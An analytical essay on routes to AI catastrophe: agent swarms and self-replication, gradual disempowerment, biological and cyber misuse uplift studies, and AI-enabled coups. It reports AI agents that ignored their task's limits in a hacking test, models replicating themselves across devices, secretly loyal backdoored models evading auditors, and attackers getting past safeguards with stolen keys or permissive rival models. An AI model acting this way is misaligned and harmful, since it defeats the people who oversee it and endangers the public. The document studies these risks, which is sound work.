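The first of these premises has the best support. At METR's current doubling time, horizons would grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in twelve. METR's assessment of Anthropic also supports it. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration. But METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence, and one company's internal figures don't show how fast the whole industry is moving.

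The second premise is weaker. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that the July agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous behaviour, switched off. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, said that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed very lax security. This is only partly reassuring, because developers could train a more capable swarm in the same way. But the goal of passing a test ends with the test, so Amodei's "similar level of misalignment" would have to include an aim that outlasted the task, and there is little evidence of one.

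Security experts disagree most about the third premise. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, one of several experts Sabin interviewed, thinks taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute adds that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep running, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. Companies can cut off agents that use commercial models, and agents that use open-weight models still need somewhere to run.

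Hijacked devices might supply that computing power. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that small models could already do many of the steps needed to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, but could not reliably complete the whole process. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would be able to do so by the end of 2026. Such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point, but Zhou and Freeman expect it might take days to double. Spreading from one device to a million takes 20 doublings, or two months at three days each.

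Stronger models completed the process in simplified tests, but researchers had removed some of the security measures, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the research, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but wrong to treat as a prediction.

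A swarm could do great damage without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions" in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, without any attack. Amodei's forecast is therefore much more plausible as a warning about very costly disruption than as a claim about the entire internet. His dates are a personal judgement, given without a calculation.

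### What Amodei wants to do with the time

Amodei's plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same access, and both he and Elon Musk supported the call to slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

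Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially at the urging of the company that is winning. A commercial motive wouldn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a reason to discount the parts that rest on his word, including the 6 to 12 months.

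In November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still regards stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this approach relies too heavily on good operations and moderate caution. He considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and says its attempt to lead by example also encourages other companies to race.

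### Could safety work keep up?

AI speeds up safety work as well as capability research, so the delay in repairs could fall below nine months. Suppose six of those months go to engineering and testing, and three to watching the model in real use and reaching decisions. If AI made engineering and testing four times as fast, the whole cycle would take 4.5 months, just under the 4.6 needed to offset the faster growth in horizons. But that speed-up would only restore the situation under the older growth rate, and any further acceleration in capability would put safety work behind again.

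AI seems to help less with safety work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests, where Newsroom America reported no useful results. A program can score plenty of capability work, such as making training code run faster, but there is no such score for whether a model has hidden goals. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research unless developers put more effort into safety. They would also have to trust the AI systems doing the work.

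A second reply is that if capability rises steadily with computing power and research effort, developers can forecast when a dangerous ability will appear and prepare for it. Shah and colleagues plan in this way for the next few increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. This is a good reason to schedule safety tests by capability rather than by date. Developers would then have notice of what is coming, but not necessarily enough time to respond. Someone would also have to be willing to stop development if the tests went badly.

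Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. He compares studying alignment in those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He would rather have an extra year or two now, when researchers can learn much more from the models.

He is right that nobody could have found the July agents' behaviour in a 2023 chatbot, but he slightly overstates his case. Researchers learned about goal misgeneralisation from agents as simple as the one that collected keys, and governments could have used the time to prepare even if researchers had learned nothing. Waiting until models are informative also has a drawback, because it means trying to slow down just when AI has become most useful to its developers and has started to speed up its own improvement.

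### Catastrophe at a slower pace

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control of AI without any sudden leap. The first arises because training works best on goals that people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise companies' profits than to make them useful to their customers. At first, improving the measure also serves the real goal, and people correct the measure when it stops doing so. As AI systems run more of society, the corrections become too complicated for people to work out. Reported crime might then fall because systems suppress complaints, while the figures people use to judge progress keep improving.

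In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well because doing so gains them influence, and society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or some other shock causes a few to fail, which disrupts the conditions that others depend on, until people can't recover control. Christiano expected very fast progress to make the story look more like the familiar sudden takeover, with the same problems arising inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

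Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power even if AI systems never seek it. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually took over these roles, people would lose much of their leverage. States funded by oil show what this could look like, since a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

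Each loss of human influence makes the next more likely. Companies that need few workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments could find it easier to ignore objections if they need few taxpayers. Every step might seem sensible to the people taking it, because a company that kept human staff out of principle would lose business to one that did not.

If AI systems did what people wanted, people could tell them to protect human interests. That would help those who own such systems or still control a government that does. It would help less if each owner's AI faithfully pursued that owner's advantage, because the problem comes from competition between owners. But voters would have years to see what was happening, and taxes and public ownership could spread the gains. The argument makes a slow loss of control plausible, but it does not show that the loss would become permanent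 before people acted.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explicitly rules out fast takeover by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to engage with, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. In his model, catastrophe comes from many harms that worsen one another, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, unemployment and accidents. For instance, a cyberattack on hospitals would kill more people during an epidemic, and more still if disinformation had persuaded people to ignore medical advice.

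Several of these harms involve misuse, so this is only partly a route to catastrophe without it. Bales also aims to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on what could go wrong rather than on benefits such as better cyber defence. Harms would have to be much larger than some of his examples to be catastrophic. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, while a catastrophe causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be more than a thousand times as costly.

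Pace still matters here, though in a weaker sense. Bales expects harm because people fail to adapt, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would have longer to adapt if AI replaced workers over fifty years instead of ten. These routes to catastrophe don't require an intelligence explosion, but they require change to outpace institutions' ability to respond.

### Mistakes under military pressure

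An AI system could also cause a catastrophe by mistake. Bales gives two ways automation could make accidents worse. Organisations might use AI because it is cheaper than people, even though it makes more errors. Or they might use AI that makes fewer errors than people but runs systems so interconnected that one failure brings them all down.

Shah and colleagues list four protections against such mistakes: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with separate safety software, and introducing it in stages. Military competition makes at least two of these harder. Dealing with extreme stakes is part of what armed forces do, and a country that fears its rival has already automated may skip the stages.

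The danger exists even without advanced AI. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, when its satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion, and a good one might do so more reliably than a tired officer. But commanders who wanted to react faster than their opponents would have a reason to remove the time Petrov had to think.

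Two automated military forces could also trigger attacks from each other. In May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, though prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. A missile strike can't be undone, whereas stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel the worst trades.

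## How could individuals and small groups use AI to cause mass harm?

An obedient AI system could help someone cause mass harm even if it had no aims of its own. Until now, few people have had both the skill and the desire to kill thousands. The worry about misuse is that AI could give the skill to people who already have the desire.

### The factors behind an attack

An attack can succeed only if someone intends it, gets hold of a capable model and gains enough uplift from it, meaning a better chance of success than other tools would give. The attacker must also complete the steps AI can't do for them and get past society's defences. These factors are quite different in biology and computing, the two areas that cause most concern.

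| Factor | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Very few people want mass death | Many people want money or secrets, but few want mass harm |
| Access | A commercial account, a stolen one or an open-weight model | The same |
| Uplift | Help with planning and with working out what went wrong | Help at almost every stage, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data |
| Steps AI can't do | Obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work | Few, apart from choosing targets and collecting payment |
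| Defences | Checks on orders for genetic material, public health measures, vaccines | Software fixes, monitoring, backups |

AI could increase the number of mass attackers by making more people able to attack, even if nobody's intentions change. Suppose one person in 100,000 would carry out a mass attack in a given year if able to. The expected number of attackers would be 0.01 a year, or one a century, if 1,000 people were able, and 10 a year if AI gave a million people the same ability. *Misuse Risks*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, cites an estimate that about 30,000 people in 2022 had the skills to follow basic instructions for assembling a virus. At the same rate, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.3 a year.

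The rate of one in 100,000 is only an illustration, and it may change as more people become able to cause mass harm. Scientists train for years among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and they have careers to lose. People who gain the ability through AI may lack these restraints, so they could be more dangerous on average. But people determined to attack may already have sought out scientific training, in which case the newcomers would be less dangerous on average.

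Attackers can also fail. If 5% of the ten attackers completed the steps that AI can't do, and defences stopped 80% of their attacks, there would be 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade.

Researchers build more detailed versions of this calculation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into parameters and asks experts how far AI would change each one, with a range around every estimate. These estimates are hard to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such models, describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge and notes that groups of experts disagree with one another. Uplift is the easiest factor to measure by experiment, and most of those experiments have been in biology.

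### Biological uplift on paper

In a 2023 demonstration described in *Misuse Risks*, students with no background in biology used chatbots to gather sensitive information about possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. This alarmed many people, but it did not show how much the students could have found with a search engine. In 2024, a US government commission on biotechnology concluded that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond existing sources of information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, argued that nobody could say confidently whether language models increase the risk without a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it.

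Models then improved, and in 2025 Anthropic ran its own trials with novices using Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But earlier uplift studies, according to the paper, had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people, and typically tested one model at a time.

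In Zhang and colleagues' study, 57 novices worked through difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had answered four of the eight sets of problems without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three of those four. This comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

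This is a large effect, but every task in the study was one that people could do at a desk.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that is a common research tool and is not known to cause disease.

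The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to have only the internet. Staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. With so few successes, the trial gave little evidence on whether AI helped. The 95% range for the ratio between the groups is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

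Partial progress is more informative. About 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the last four tasks. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models therefore probably helped novices a little, and a large effect is unlikely.

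A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, some scientific training or a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Why good advice can fail at the bench

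An obvious explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep cells free of contamination, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. That explains why so few people succeeded in either group, but not, by itself, why AI made so little difference.

Suppose a novice needs both a correct plan and the manual skill to carry it out, and one novice in ten has that skill. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 20% to 80%, the chance of success rises from 2% to 8%, which is still a fourfold improvement. For the advantage to disappear, either the internet group must have found correct plans anyway, or the AI group must have failed to turn the advice into correct plans.

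Both seem to have happened. People in the internet group had weeks to search and unlimited attempts, which could make up for worse advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show things that text can only describe.

Novices also struggled to get good advice from the models or to recognise bad advice. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right things. An expert might have caught the mistakes. Experts also write most benchmark questions, and they include details that a beginner would not know to mention. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in desk-based tasks, where models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

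Some of these obstacles may not last. Better models will make fewer mistakes, and people are getting more practice with them. AI may also help a trained biologist more than a beginner, which matters if the attackers are a small group that includes one or two scientists. Anthropic says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it cannot give the same assurance about its current models. No public trial of comparable size has tested either current models or trained scientists.

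### Forecasts of epidemic risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. In the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over ten years, those annual risks add up to about 3% and 14% respectively.

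Models were already close to meeting that condition. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model in a 2025 study outscored 94% of expert virologists on such a test. But the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that a high test score brings the full increase in risk.

The institute tested this by surveying 77 forecasters and experts about the trial before they knew its results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

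They also considered a future trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, and their median estimate of the risk was then 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would thus only roughly double the estimated risk. This makes sense if much of the risk comes from other sources, such as laboratory accidents, which the institute also counts as "human-caused".

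These numbers are useful mainly for judging which way, and roughly how far, evidence should move an estimate. Their absolute level is very uncertain. The middle half of the answers in the first survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, and a year without an epidemic would hardly show which answer was right.

### Cyberattacks by people using AI

Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so AI can carry out much more of the attack itself. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that had used AI to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals. In a typical operation, people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, while teams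 of AI agents looked for weaknesses, broke in and copied the data.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to target European political parties, media, research institutes and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and separately took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian-speaking espionage group used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected.

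None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, and not all of them needed much expertise. Anthropic had earlier analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that skill at coordinating AI systems had replaced technical skill as what set the most dangerous users apart.

Anthropic's cases are good evidence that small groups are using AI in serious attacks, but weaker evidence that AI made those groups more capable. The company chose the most notable cases it had found, can see only what people do with its own models, and had no comparison group of similar attackers without AI. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is plausible but is the company's own judgement.

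The harm in these cases was also far from catastrophic. According to *Misuse Risks*, the faulty security update that disrupted airlines and hospitals in 2024 cost more than $5 billion, so an attack would have to do up to twenty times as much damage to reach $100 billion. Most of the attackers Anthropic describes wanted to make money, steal secrets or cause political embarrassment, so a catastrophe would probably require a rarer motive, or an attack that spread much further than planned.

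### Flaws found and flaws exploited

AI has greatly increased the number of known software flaws that an attacker might use. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

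Attackers have so far used very few of these flaws. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number newly known to have been exploited rose by only 10%, to 495. That was 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 published, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers publicly credited to AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

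The falling percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because a company's safety depends on how many flaws attackers use, and thousands of unused ones do not make it any safer. Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner, with the median delay between an exploited flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. The 1,061 flaws are also a small fraction of those that VulnCheck now attributes to AI, and evidence of exploitation often appears long after publication.

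Google's figures show a sharper rise. Its researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Google counts far fewer flaws than VulnCheck, so their figures are not directly comparable, but in each, exploitation either grew much more slowly than discovery or fell well short of an explosion.

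Neither count measures damage. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data were in software for managing websites, many of them in small add-ons. One flaw in a product that hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on could cause more damage than hundreds of those.

### How capabilities reach more people

In the opening calculation, the number of people able to cause mass harm depends on who can use a dangerous AI capability. A company's safeguards apply only to the copies of a model that it controls, and people can get dangerous capabilities outside that control in several ways.

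Open-weight models offer the most direct route to misuse, because users can remove the safeguards and run the models without a company monitoring them. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If those lags applied to a dangerous new capability, it would be available without safeguards within months of its release in a closed model. The lag would be longer if the capability first appeared in an unreleased model.

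Stealing access can be faster. Many of the attackers in Anthropic's September report used stolen keys, the codes that let a customer's software connect to a model. The key's owner pays for the attacker's use of the model, and the activity appears to come from the owner. The French-speaking activist used this method in a month-long campaign. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude.

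A company can't recall a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen key. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many people can access a model's parameters without someone else's approval, and having staff work through secure interfaces instead.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its parameters. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The technique is standard and often legitimate, but Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories have used fake accounts to distil Claude without permission. The largest campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

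A model distilled from Claude does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning improves performance on nearly everything. Anthropic competes with the laboratories doing the distilling, so its account warrants some caution, and Anthropic does not say how much sooner distillation lets them catch up.

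Some people use whichever model will help. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the operator of a platform for life scientists arranged for a rival company's more permissive model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but the case shows that one company's refusals achieve little if another model of similar ability is more likely to comply.

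In a second case, safeguards did block a researcher planning risky work on a virus from using Anthropic's stronger models, and the older models gave help that the company judged to be mostly clerical. People who disguise their location or buy stolen access also presumably think closed models offer something open ones don't.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI can find software flaws as easily for someone who wants to fix them as for someone who wants to exploit them. If a program has 100 flaws, and its owner and an attacker independently find the same share of them, the attacker can use any they found that the owner hasn't fixed.

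| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if customers install every fix | Usable flaws if customers install half the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better AI tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first. If customers install every fix, the tools later help the owner instead, once the attacker has few flaws left to find. If customers install only half the fixes, the tools keep helping the attacker. The balance between attacker and owner therefore depends at least as much on how quickly people update their software as on how good AI is at finding flaws.

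In early 2026, an autonomous AI agent run by security researchers found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. According to Google's researchers, a group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in within a week. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws.

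Attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever looks first. Software makers can examine their code before anyone else sees it, and Garrity argues that for now, giving defenders more advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. Open-weight models trail the strongest models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. This gap could give defenders a head start, provided they get the strongest models early and use the time to install fixes.

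Garrity also thinks people have exaggerated the danger. By the time of the VulnCheck report, Anthropic's project to find flaws in widely used software had reported more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published records of a flaw, and attackers had exploited one of those. This is some evidence against a surge in new attacks. It could equally mean that thousands of real flaws are still unfixed, and an attacker with a comparable model might find them before anyone fixes them.

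The case for wide access is that most defenders don't work for large technology companies. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may never get onto a list of approved users, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's staff found after the July break-in. Wide access helps these defenders most with work they can finish quickly, because a model that finds fifty flaws in a hospital's systems is of limited use if the hospital has nobody to repair them.

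Shah and colleagues suggest using AI for that part of the job too, to rapidly fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Attackers can act as soon as they find a weakness, but the operator of a power grid has to check that a repair won't cause a blackout. AI could speed up the checking, but operators would probably still be slower than attackers.

The argument for wide access is much weaker in biology. *Misuse Risks* cites estimates that developing a new virus might cost about $100,000 and developing a vaccine more than $1 billion. The comparison exaggerates the attacker's advantage, since one vaccine can protect billions of people, and measures such as cleaner indoor air work against many diseases at once. But a cure can't be distributed like a software update. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it while the disease spread.

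## Could those who control the strongest AI use it to seize power?

People who want to take over a country would do better with AI that nobody else has, whereas terrorists benefit when dangerous AI becomes cheap and easy to get. Governments, AI companies and a few leaders inside them are the most likely to have such exclusive AI. They decide who uses the strongest systems and on what terms, so they would not need to steal an account or get around a safeguard.

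The desire to seize power is also much more common than the desire to kill thousands of people. Leaders have often tried to take power illegally or to keep it after their terms ended. But most dictatorships have eventually fallen, so a coup would be a catastrophe only if it led to mass death or if AI helped the new rulers stay in power permanently.

### Rulers who need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. It could be secretly loyal to the plotters while working for someone else. And it could give the plotters abilities their opponents lack.

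Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Replacing them with AI systems trained to obey the ruler would remove that check. In December 2024, for example, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but many soldiers and police officers held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within about three hours.

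A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 100 helpers and each has a 3% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 5%. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, the chance would be 74%. Real helpers influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a small group would still be less likely to be exposed.

Copies of one AI model are much more alike than soldiers are, so if one copy obeys an unlawful order, most of the others probably will too. Developers could instead train every copy of an army's AI to refuse such orders, which might make it a better safeguard than the soldiers it replaced. But whoever controlled the training could remove that safeguard from every copy at once.

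Exclusive access to the strongest AI could help plotters even if many people opposed them. Davidson and colleagues worry about skills such as military planning, cyberattack and weapons research. If one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, as Chan and colleagues calculate for expert-level AI, whoever controlled those chips could out-plan opponents who had only weaker systems.

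Governments can also influence who gets access to leading AI models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case government decisions about access. There may be good security reasons for deciding case by case, but a government that didn't have to explain its decisions could also use them to favour its allies.

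### Hidden loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or organisation without telling the people who use or inspect it. An army or ministry might adopt such a model and discover its loyalty only during a crisis.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can already build demonstration versions of secretly loyal models that escape detection by auditors who see only a model's answers. It also cites a leading model in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The demonstrations expose a weakness in testing. The second case is weaker evidence, because favouring someone's opinions is very different from helping that person take power, and the behaviour could have been accidental.

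Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects the danger to become serious once AI can do AI research by itself, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. But Banerjee thinks investigators would know roughly whom to look for, because the most likely beneficiaries are about 25 senior officials and executives, or 500 to 2,000 people counting every insider with access to training.

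A government that suspected one company's model could have other companies' models check its work, since a plotter is unlikely to have compromised all of them. This check depends on the companies having similarly capable models, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that a sudden jump in capability could also bring executives "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert their own systems, so the temptation could grow just as the check weakened.

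### Why obedient AI could be dangerous

The philosopher Simon Friederich, whose argument Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take up, assumes AI that is far more capable than people and always tries to do what its operators want. He argues that anyone with a near-monopoly on such AI would have more power than any existing technology provides, including nuclear weapons. Even if the first operators used it well, they might change their minds or lose control of it to someone worse.

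Friederich thinks the danger of misaligned AI would mostly pass once people had learned how to align it, whereas obedient AI would remain dangerous for as long as it existed. Even a 1% chance each year that someone used obedient AI to seize lasting power would add up to a 63% chance over a century.

This calculation assumes that societies never get better at controlling the people in charge. Some countries have kept their armies under civilian control for centuries, partly by dividing authority over them. Friederich replies that other people would have to enforce legal limits on a leader's use of AI, because a system that obeyed the leader would not resist. That is true of a system that obeys one person, but designers could build one that needs several independent officials to approve its most dangerous actions. Anyone plotting to seize power would then have to win over those officials or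 change the system.

The threat also depends on AI being reliable. Plotters would need more reliable AI than most users do, because a failed coup could put them in prison and they could hardly rehearse one openly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been poorly suited to a coup, since they ignored the limits of their task and left a long record of their plans.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that coup leaders would have to trust AI with a great deal of power and could not easily have people supervise it, so a misaligned system might keep the power for itself. Better alignment would make a coup less risky for its leaders, which is one reason Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse.

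### War between major powers

Governments could also misuse AI against other countries. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers catastrophes that result from human decisions about AI. Three of its categories involve an obvious disaster or a breakdown of society. Severity here means how likely a scenario is to cause an existential catastrophe if it happens.

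| Category | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI makes a war more likely or more destructive | Moderate | High |
| Totalitarianism | A group uses AI to impose its rule or values on nearly everyone, permanently | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay | Dangerous weapons spread, automated systems fail or society loses any shared sense of what is true | High | Moderate to low |

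These ratings are Martin's first impressions and are not based on a model or data. The report also draws on a 2019 survey in which AI researchers divided the risk among several scenarios. Going by the median answers, about 40% of the risk came from war, misuse and other scenarios outside the main AI takeover stories. But the researchers' median confidence in their estimates was only 2 out of 7.

Martin ranks war highest because new technologies have often been destructive in wars and some of the relevant weapons look feasible soon. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* expects capabilities that depend mainly on software, such as cyberattacks, to arrive sooner than large forces of autonomous drones, which depend on hardware.

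AI could also give a country a reason to start a war. In one of Martin's scenarios, tension between the United States and China over Taiwan and advanced AI leads to an arms race, then to a war more destructive than a nuclear one. Suppose a country's leaders think they have a 40% chance of winning a war today but only a 5% chance in two years, when their rival's AI will have improved. If they also expect the rival to dominate them after that, they may attack now. They could do so even if they are wrong about the rival's progress, so this route to catastrophe requires only that leaders fear a rival will gain a decisive lead.

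Nuclear weapons weaken this reasoning, because a country that can destroy its attacker has less reason to fear conquest. The weapons would offer less protection if leaders believed that AI could find or disable them. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that automated command systems might make some decisions more precise and considered, but warns that they could escalate a conflict faster.

Martin rates totalitarianism as less plausible, partly because totalitarian states are rare. AI could make such states more stable through surveillance, persuasion and an automated economy that is easier to control centrally. Surveillance might begin for a good reason, such as stopping terrorists from using AI to make weapons, and then expand to political opponents.

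### How a lead of months could become decisive

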